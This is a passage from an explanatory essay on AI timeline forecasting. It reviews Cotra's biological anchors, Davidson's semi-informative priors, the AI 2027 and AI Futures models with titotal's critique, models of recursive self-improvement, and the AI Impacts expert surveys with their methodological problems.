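4. Algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same performance from less computation.

Multiplying spending by computation per dollar and by algorithmic efficiency gives the "effective compute" that a developer can afford in a given year. Transformative AI becomes feasible in the first year when effective compute exceeds the amount required.

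Researchers can measure past prices, spending and algorithmic gains, but they have to judge how each will grow. Estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative model rest almost entirely on judgment. Cotra's ran from 10²⁴ operations, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, AI developers would reach those two figures 28 years apart. Cotra weighted and combined the anchors, which produced a probability of transformative AI of 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050, with a median of 2052.

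Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2021 that the brain's use of computation is no guide to an AI's because the two work so differently. He also thought the method had a bad record, because the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that he valued the report more for its loose bounds on the date than for any particular year. In his view, if developers can reach transformative AI by training ever larger models, the anchors give some idea of how long that could take, and a cleverer way of building it would only bring the date forward.

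This is a reasonable defence of the approach, but a loose upper bound doesn't justify a median of 2052, and the bound holds only for people who already believe that enough training would produce transformative AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defends the track record of trend-based forecasts. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance by 2028 since 2001. Both dates look better now than most people would have expected at the time. But neither has arrived yet, and Moravec's first predicted date passed without human-level AI, though he had moved it to 2040 by 1999. So far, the evidence for the method is mostly that other forecasters have moved towards it.

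Economic trends were also hard to project. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept Cotra's anchors and added the effect of AI automating AI research. With his settings, it gave a date of about 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. Updating these inputs, which had looked like the measurable part of the model, moved the forecast about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

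### Semi-informative priors

Davidson had taken a very different approach in 2021. His "semi-informative priors" method treats AI research as a series of trials, all of which have so far failed to produce the kind of AI being forecast, and estimates how likely the next few are to succeed. It does not take into account what current AI can do.

The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from past successes and failures. In a simple generalisation, let $p$ be the probability of success on the very first trial. After $n$ failures, the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ trials is

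$$\frac{m}{n + m + \frac{1}{p} - 1}$$

If each calendar year is one trial and the count begins in 1956, when AI became a recognised field, there were 64 failures before 2020 and there are 16 more trials before 2036. Laplace's original rule sets $p$, the chance of success in the first year, at one half, which gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. But hardly anybody in 1956 should have thought success within a year was that likely. Setting $p$ at 1 in 100 gives 9%, and 1 in 300 gives 4%. Starting the count in 2000 raises the 9% to 12%.

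Davidson also considered other definitions of a trial. If each researcher-year counts as one, recent decades contain far more trials than the 1950s did, and the coming years will contain even more, which raises the probability of success in the near future. He gave weights to many such versions and adjusted the weights based on the record of failure. Epoch AI lists the resulting probabilities as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

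Because the calculation's only hard evidence is the history of failure to build AGI, it is a useful guard against excitement about the latest system. For the same reason, it doesn't account for partial progress. A year in which AI researchers made no progress and a year in which they got nine tenths of the way to AGI both count as one failure.

One model gives a 47% probability of transformative AI by 2050, and the other gives 11%. When Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted each of five models, one person gave semi-informative priors half of the total weight and another gave them 8%. The combined estimate for 2050 was 27%. This fairly summarizes the staff's opinions, but the models don't show which of them deserves more trust, and that choice changes the probability more than almost any input does.

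### The model behind *AI 2027*

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think that METR's time horizons are now better evidence of how far AI has to go than comparisons with biology are, so they use that benchmark instead. They published two models with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The simpler one extends the trend in METR's 80% horizons, not the 50% ones, until it reaches a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

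| Input | Value in April 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 15 minutes | Measured by METR |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (range 2.5 to 9) | Judged from METR's data |
| Shape of the trend | 45% accelerating, 10% slowing, otherwise exponential | Judged |
| Shortening of each doubling, if accelerating | 10% | Judged |
| Horizon of a superhuman coder | 1.5 months (Nikola Jurkovic) or 10 years (Eli Lifland) | Judged |
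| Effect of AI on the speed of software research | 1.1 times at the start, rising to 8.5 times (Lifland) | Judged |

The simulation draws values from these ranges, finds when the horizon reaches the threshold, adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and then shortens the wait to account for AI's help with the research. Only the first row is a direct measurement, and the model treated it as exact, although METR's own estimate included uncertainty. The two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80, or more than six doublings.

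### When each doubling is faster than the last

The shape of the trend matters a great deal. If the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction $a$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T \times \frac{1-(1-a)^n}{a}$$

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, $n$ doublings take $40 \times (1 - 0.9^n)$ months in total. This total never exceeds 40 months, however large $n$ is, so the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months. The table shows the wait from a 12-hour horizon, the value for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

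| Each doubling is shorter by | Work-year | Ten work-years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain exponential) | 30 months | 43 months | Never |
| 5% | 25 months | 34 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 22 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| 15% | 19 months | 22 months | 27 months |

Assuming a 10% shortening moves the forecast date for a work-year eight months earlier, and the date for ten work-years 16 months earlier. It also makes these dates less sensitive to errors about what AI can do today. If the true horizon is 1.2 hours instead of 12, a plain exponential reaches a work-year 13 months later, while the accelerating curve reaches it only about five months later.

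titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, made this point about the original model in June 2025. titotal is a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. The infinity in that model arrives after 45 months even if the starting horizon is a nanosecond. A Reddit user had tried something similar, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

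The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, argues against changing the horizon alone. It holds that doubling speed depends on how capable AI already is, so a less capable AI should also be doubling more slowly. In the example above, an AI with a horizon of 1.2 hours would then need 5.7 months for its next doubling instead of four, and the delay would be about 17 months, longer than on the plain exponential.

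That solves the problem of the nanoseconds, but only if doublings got faster because horizons got longer, which the data can't establish. Doublings have been faster since 2024, but Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he leaned towards another explanation, the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, partly because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks that nobody expects to accelerate in this way.

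The case for acceleration therefore rests mainly on two theoretical arguments. The first is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. If such an AI will ever exist, the trend has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. The second is that later doublings should be easier, because going from one-year to two-year projects takes more of the same planning and error-correction, while going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take new knowledge.

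titotal replied that with the model's central settings, the horizon would at some point go from a thousand work-years to ten thousand in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff would barely change in five weeks, and the model counts AI's own help with research separately, so it is hard to see what would cause the jump.

Even if both theoretical arguments are right, they don't show when the bend begins. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own experience of coding, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. They implied a shortening of about 7% per doubling between tasks of a few hours and tasks of a few weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. He concluded that the curve was probably too aggressive at short horizons, but kept it because he hadn't found a better one that was as simple. He is open about this, but one of the most influential numbers in the forecast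 still comes from one person's sense of how much harder a four-month project is than a one-month project.

### The rest of titotal's critique, and what the authors changed

titotal also ran the model backwards. Its equation for AI's contribution to research implied that progress in 2022 had run at about 0.6 on a scale where the 2025 value was 1.1. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. And with this contribution included, even the version labelled "exponential" was accelerating.

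The second and more elaborate model began with RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to predict when AI would match the best people on the test. titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the fit, though Lifland said the fit had informed those dates. A graph that the group had circulated as its prediction came from neither model.

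The most general criticism was that many curves fit the same few points. titotal drew six, each with a plausible story, and their forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to ten years away, or never. Separately, titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

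The authors agreed with this last criticism and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The poor fit to the past came largely from a bug in the code, and fixing it moved the median by nine months. The changes, along with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of the authors' own, moved the simpler model's median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

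The AI 2027 forecasters rejected the conclusion that their model was too poor to use. People have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to start law school, and the forecasters think intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* agrees with them on one point, that the critic titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

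Whether a flawed model is better than intuition depends on how people use it. For someone asking whether a superhuman coder in 2027 was a serious possibility, 55% and 30% lead to much the same answer. But many readers took the technical appendices as evidence that the date was derived from the data, and it wasn't. One commenter under titotal's post suggested treating the model as a check that the authors' expectations didn't contradict known trends, which seems about right.

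In December 2025 the group replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. Its first stage, which covers the automation of coding, still depends on METR's trend, but growth in computing power, staff and AI's own help can now make that trend speed up or slow down. The second stage covers "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, and ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher. The third covers what happens when AI does all the research. The group says that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

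With central settings, the new model's forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the accelerating version of the old model. Nearly all of this five-year change came from rethinking the model. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years to a smaller boost from AI before coding is fully automated, about one year to slower growth in computing power and staff, and about one year to the limited supply of computing power for experiments. The last year comes from revised settings, with only 0.6 years of it due to time horizons having grown more slowly than expected.

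The forecasters also adjust their models' results. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's median date for the automation of coding was then about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for TED-AI, the AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, was a year and a half earlier than the model's. The forecasters' later updates in 2026 moved the dates earlier again, in November because AI was already speeding up research more than they had assumed in the model.

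### Does AI's help with research compound?

That speed-up is now the most disputed part of these models. AI can make research faster without setting off a runaway process, because research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by the researcher Thomas Kwa, contains a standard equation for this. Let $S$ be software efficiency (how much AI developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power), $R$ the research output, and $\beta$ a number that measures how quickly improvements get harder. The growth rate of $S$ is then

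$$\frac{R}{S^{\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5, software that is ten times as efficient needs about 3.2 times as much research to keep improving at the same rate. If the better AI raises research output by a factor of five, progress accelerates and each improvement speeds up the next. If it raises output by a factor of two, AI is still helping a lot, but the growth rate falls unless people add more staff or computing power. Kwa puts $\beta$ between 0.3 and 1, so the required increase in research output could be anything from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10.

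The original *AI 2027* model had in effect set $\beta$ to zero. If AI doubled the pace of software research, the pace stayed doubled for ever, and its developers hadn't realised they were assuming this. Correcting the assumption accounted for part of the two-year delay described above. In the new model's central case, better research taste alone doesn't sustain a runaway process, since each doubling of AI's research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. At the end of 2025, the group best known for describing an intelligence explosion therefore thought this form of it was less likely than not, although growing computing power could still carry AI to superintelligence.

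The economics paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops. In the first, better AI speeds up research in several fields that help each other. In the second, better AI makes the economy richer, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simulation based on AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time.

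That simulation assumes full automation, which is what the sceptics doubt. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI will become central to AI research, but that friction will keep the gains from compounding because adding agents and computing power produces increasing repetition and waste. On that view, progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work supports this view. If agents remain unreliable at short tasks, people have to keep checking their work, and checking becomes the bottleneck.

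In the simplest case, AI does a fraction $f$ of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, so research goes $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. Automating half of the work doubles the speed, 90% makes it ten times as fast and 99% a hundred times. Most of the gain comes from the last few percent, which are also the hardest to automate. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks from unautomated tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, so the two sides disagree mainly about how quickly AI will take over those tasks.

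Some of the disagreement is also over what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note on a paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists about simple models of this feedback, objects that people define the term very differently. Under a weak definition, any help that AI gives to AI research counts, so the process began some time ago. A forecaster needs to know, more narrowly, whether capabilities will grow faster than they do now.

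METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate shows that AI's help may already be large, but not whether that help compounds. A single speed-up could occur whether AI progress drives further progress by itself or needs ever more computing power to continue, and Imas and Garicano's work on inputs suggests that spending accounts for much of the recent acceleration. Repeated measurements would be far more informative if they showed the speed-up growing while the company's computing power and staff grew no faster than before.

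### How to check a model

The easiest check is a sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time to show how far the forecast date moves. This helps readers understand a forecast better than the median alone would. In the AI Futures Model, Kwa found that changing only the parameter for whether doublings get easier could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential with his own settings, the date became 2034, five years later than before. When he also used the faster recent doubling time of about four months, it became 2030.

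Changing inputs one at a time can miss the effect of combining them. In Kwa's model, setting only $\beta$ to a pessimistic 0.9 still gives a forecast of about 2034. The forecast moves past 2036 only if $\beta$ is high and automation is also very slow.

Farmer and Lafond could backtest forecasts for 53 technologies, but timeline models are much harder to backtest. Kwa thinks backtesting his model is probably not feasible, because it mainly describes what happens when AI does more AI research, and AI did very little of that before 2025. titotal ran a model backwards, which is a weaker form of backtesting, and still found a bug that the model's developers had missed.

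The remaining test is to publish predictions about things that will happen sooner, such as next year's time horizons or the speed-up at AI companies, and compare them with the results. The AI Futures Model failed such a test in November 2026 because its prediction of the speed-up was too cautious. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to make these comparisons systematically and to challenge the models' main assumptions, because the stakes are similar to those in climate modelling or macroeconomic forecasting.

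A third check is for someone else to model the same thing. Kwa's model has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and makes several assumptions that should push its forecast later. For instance, it assumes that AI never automates all of the work and that capabilities accelerate only if the inputs do. Its median for 99% automation of AI research was still 2032, and Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are robust to a good deal of simplification.

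This is good evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on a bug or on the accelerating curve, but weaker evidence that the date is right, because the rebuilt model was only partly independent. Kwa took his inputs largely from other timeline models and from asking people, and spent about 15 hours on the project. If everyone in this small field overestimates how readily better benchmark scores turn into automated work, both models will have the same error.

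Kwa thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress hits a wall. By a wall he means something like slower growth in computing power and staff from about 2030, with no new breakthroughs in design and no other way for companies to improve performance by spending money. Someone who expects such a wall can accept all of his equations and still expect a much later date.

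## Surveys of AI researchers

The judgements in timeline models come from a small group of people who read each other's work. A survey averages the judgements of hundreds or thousands of researchers, so no one person's intuition can change the result much. Donald Michie polled AI and computing researchers as early as 1972. The main source today is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016.

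### How the survey works

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. The first two rounds covered the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and the 2023 round added three more conferences and a journal. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI would not be especially likely to reply. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

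AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited (10%) replied. Removing those invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents.

Each respondent answers a random selection of the questions. The instructions for HLMI are to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, while the other half estimate the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

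Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve that shows how the probability rises over time. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's points. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that the curve for person $i$ gives to HLMI by year $t$, the aggregate for $N$ people is the plain average:

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which $A(t)$ reaches 50%. People usually call it the median, but it isn't the middle respondent's date. If three people put the probability of HLMI by some year at 95%, 30% and 25%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think it unlikely.

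| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The date hardly moved in the first six years (later corrections to the analysis changed 2059 to 2060). It then shifted earlier by 13 years in about 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider range of venues doesn't seem to explain the shift, because the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held very similar opinions to the rest.

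The respondents' forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 rounds had 32 tasks in common, from folding laundry to writing songs, and their expected dates became one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. If respondents had worked out a date for HLMI by thinking about what AI still had to learn, a 13-year change should have come with larger changes in the task forecasts. It seems more likely that ChatGPT changed their general impression of how fast the field was moving.

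The 2042 date is also older than it looks, because respondents gave it in the month that OpenAI released o1, when METR's longest time horizon was about 40 minutes. It predates the following 21 months of progress, so it does not show what researchers thought in the autumn of 2026.

### Tasks and occupations

The survey's second question about human-level performance is when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. In 2023 the 50% date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the one for HLMI. In the latest round it was 2098, 56 years after the one for HLMI.

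Machines being able to do every task and machines being able to do every occupation are nearly the same event, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Delays in deployment shouldn't explain the gap between the forecasts, because respondents were also told to consider feasibility, not adoption, when answering the occupation question, though some may have ignored this.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they note that the questions were presented differently. Only the HLMI question asks people to assume that science will continue undisrupted. The occupation question comes at the end of a series, after respondents have considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers and have named a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Considering specific jobs first may make people more cautious. For the last jobs to be automated, respondents most often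 chose the category "Computer and Mathematical", ahead of science and healthcare, so many AI researchers named work much like their own.

Forecasts for HLMI are much earlier than forecasts for the automation of occupations, and most readers hear only about HLMI. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* left the occupation answers out of its headline forecast and acknowledged that this biased the result. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined 20 academic works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two results, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

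### A year or a probability

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers asked to name a year for each probability expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, 17 years away. Those asked to give a probability for each year expected an even chance by 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned researchers to the two groups at random, so the difference comes from the wording.

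The raw answers varied with how the question was asked. Respondents asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%. For full automation of labour, one group's median answer was a 50% chance in 70 years, while the other's was a 10% chance within 50 years.

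Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives the two equal weight. Its date of 2047 therefore combines their results, 2040 and 2057, and a third wording might well have changed it.

In 196 cases, people mistakenly gave a lower probability that an event would have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. AI Impacts removed these answers. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

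The questions about human extinction gave more consistent results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the finding is robust because four versions of the question in 2023 all produced medians of 5% or 10%. But the four versions are very similar. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

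### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to test how much the results depended on the statistical methods. He began with the gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers and so can match any two of a person's answers, but not always all three. A gamma curve closely fits the median answers for HLMI, which were 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. If it passes through the first two points, it reaches 90% at about 53 years.

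Other fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of the event not happening from one in ten to one in 5,000. AI Impacts had fitted the curves by minimising squared differences in probability, which treats that error like a move from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points exactly, and the aggregate hardly changed, since most of the original fits had been acceptable.

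The method of combining the curves matters much more. How sure the most confident people are has little effect on the average. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, a tenfold drop, the average only falls to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. That method fails on the survey data because so many people's curves reach 0% or 100%, and it would also be a bad choice if those people are just overconfident.

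Adamczewski used the median probability for each year instead, though he said he had very low confidence that this was an improvement. He also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each equal weight.

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
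| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table has 2110 for full automation where the published paper has 2116.)

Before these changes, the forecast gave AI an even chance of matching people at everything by the late 2040s. With them, it implies that AI probably won't have done so by then. This doesn't make 2073 the true expert view. Pooling the two questions is sensible if they mean the same thing, since there is then no reason to prefer the earlier answer. But if respondents understood them differently, the combined curve isn't a forecast for either question. It is safer to report both dates.

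The reanalysis is most useful for showing how widely opinions vary, which earlier charts only partly showed. On the combined question, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near zero and near 100%, so few respondents gave an answer close to the average.

AI researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this, and only 10% said "A lot".

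### Other surveys of researchers

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a separate survey of machine-learning researchers from late 2019. Its 50% date for machines that can do every or almost every task that humans can do now was 2060, almost the same as in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 rounds. This suggests that these dates weren't peculiar to one questionnaire. But the 2019 survey was only partly independent, because it contacted some of the 2016 respondents again and Baobao Zhang had also worked on the 2016 study.

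Respondents to a survey from October 2026 gave much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, about two thirds thought AGI already existed or expected it by 2031.

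This isn't directly comparable with 2042, because "a wide range of intellectual tasks" is a much easier standard to meet than every task and leaves out physical work. With 103 people, the two-thirds figure could also be off by about nine points from chance alone, even if they were a random sample of the field.

The respondents were less sure how AGI would be reached, with just over half saying it needed a fundamental breakthrough. If nobody who thinks AGI already exists gave that answer, at least 18% of the sample expect both a fundamental breakthrough and AGI within five years. The timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict, so these forecasts deserve less trust than forecasts based on methods that already work.

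### Milestones that can be checked

It is too early to check the dates for HLMI, but the survey also covers narrower milestones. The 2016 respondents expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do that in 2022. They expected AI to outperform truck drivers by 2027, which may turn out to be too early if LeCun is right about self-driving cars.

The 2023 round covered 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, even if it chose not to. The forecasts gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch, fine-tune a language model without help, and produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one. The forecasts for the two software tasks look reasonable or slightly cautious, given that Claude Opus 4.6 was already completing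 half of METR's 12-hour tasks in February 2026.

Respondents expected six tasks to take longer than ten years:

| Task | Expected wait from 2023 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 years | 2035 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 years | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 years | 2042 |
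| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 years | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years | 2050 |

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The date of 2050 seems inconsistent with the survey's other answers, because it is three years after machines are predicted to outperform people at every task.

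The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. An unverified proof was announced in November 2026, and if it is correct, it came 24 years earlier than the survey forecast. Even a correct proof might not count, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude and the survey asked what AI could do.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites the collection of manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that many of them come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians then only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. The same unreleased model was used for a September claim about the Navier–Stokes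 equations, the subject of another Millennium problem. The Clay Institute awards a prize only if a solution has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so none of the autumn's claims could win one before late 2028.

The 2045 forecast for publishable theorems is more likely to be proved wrong soon. Even if every claim about a Millennium problem collapses, the forecast will fail if some of OpenAI's theorems are correct and interesting enough for a top journal. The computer can mostly settle whether they are correct, but referees will have to decide whether they are interesting enough.

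Machine-learning research is harder to judge. The evaluations that models designed for METR fall well short of a high-quality paper, but they don't suggest that models will need until 2042 to produce one.

Respondents may also have misjudged the order in which AI would gain abilities. They expected it to wire a house five years before it could prove publishable theorems, but so far mathematics has moved faster than robotics. Their forecasts could be too late for mathematics and still too early for manual work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires both, so early success in mathematics isn't enough to show that the 2042 forecast is too late.

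### Expertise and who replies

People who publish in machine learning may not be able to forecast its progress. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general, and that experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years, which is little experience for forecasting 25 years ahead.

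People who run these surveys argue that AI researchers are worth asking because they know the technology and have watched it develop, and because the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even if most of the guesses are bad. Averaging works best when people's errors are independent. AI researchers read the same papers and saw ChatGPT come out in the same month, so they probably share many errors, which averaging won't remove.

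The limited evidence on recent accuracy slightly favours the researchers. Todd found that AI experts underestimated progress over 18 months, but did better than superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on other questions. But short-term results don't yet favour either short or long timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later. Panels that score their members can test forecasting skill more systematically than a one-off survey can.

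The other dispute is about who chooses to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the 2023 survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. If people who share that concern were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how common it is.

Grace and colleagues looked for bias in who responded to their survey and found none large enough to affect the results much. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. Comparing these rates is a good way to check whether, say, one country is over-represented, but it can't rule out that within every group, the people most excited or worried about AI were more likely to respond.

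With a response rate of 15%, a moderate difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents would noticeably skew the survey's average. If respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 a 50% chance on average, and non-respondents would have given it 30%, the average for everyone invited would be 33%.

The mix of respondents also affects the date. In 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The difference was far larger in 2016, when those from Asia expected it in 30 years and those from North America in 74. A survey round with more replies from Asia would produce an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind.

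The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks so too, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws names. Those researchers see unreleased models and know more about what is coming. They also have careers, and often shares, that depend on AI doing well, so it isn't clear that including more of them would improve the forecast.

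### What a survey can say about one person's claim

A survey can show how unusual a claim is among researchers. In 2023, at least 15% of respondents thought HLMI was as likely as not to arrive within ten years. This is one of the survey's more robust results because it held for both wordings of the question. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, at least 15% put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 4% or less. The views that HLMI will probably arrive by 2033 and that it almost certainly won't arrive by 2043 are therefore both minority views, but neither is a fringe view among researchers.

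Greater certainty was much rarer. Of the respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 90% likely, only about 15% answered 15 years or less. Anyone who gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within five years was far from the mainstream.

Small differences between a forecast and a survey result mean very little, because rewording the survey question can move the date by 17 years. A forecaster's median of 2035, for example, doesn't really contradict a survey result of 2042. A claim about purely digital work, such as Musk's, could also come true long before machines can do every task.

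A large difference between one researcher's forecast and the survey results doesn't show which is right. Klainerman mentions Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher who reportedly put the risk of human extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In the latest survey, the median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 10%, with no time limit, and only about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. Williams is an outlier, but he works at one of the companies that the survey probably under-represents. We can't tell from the survey whether he has seen better evidence than the others or has spent his time among people who already agreed with him.

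## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to questions with deadlines, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. A survey gives every respondent equal weight, regardless of how well they have forecast before. Much of what researchers know about tournaments comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has run them since the 1980s.

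### Experts and superforecasters

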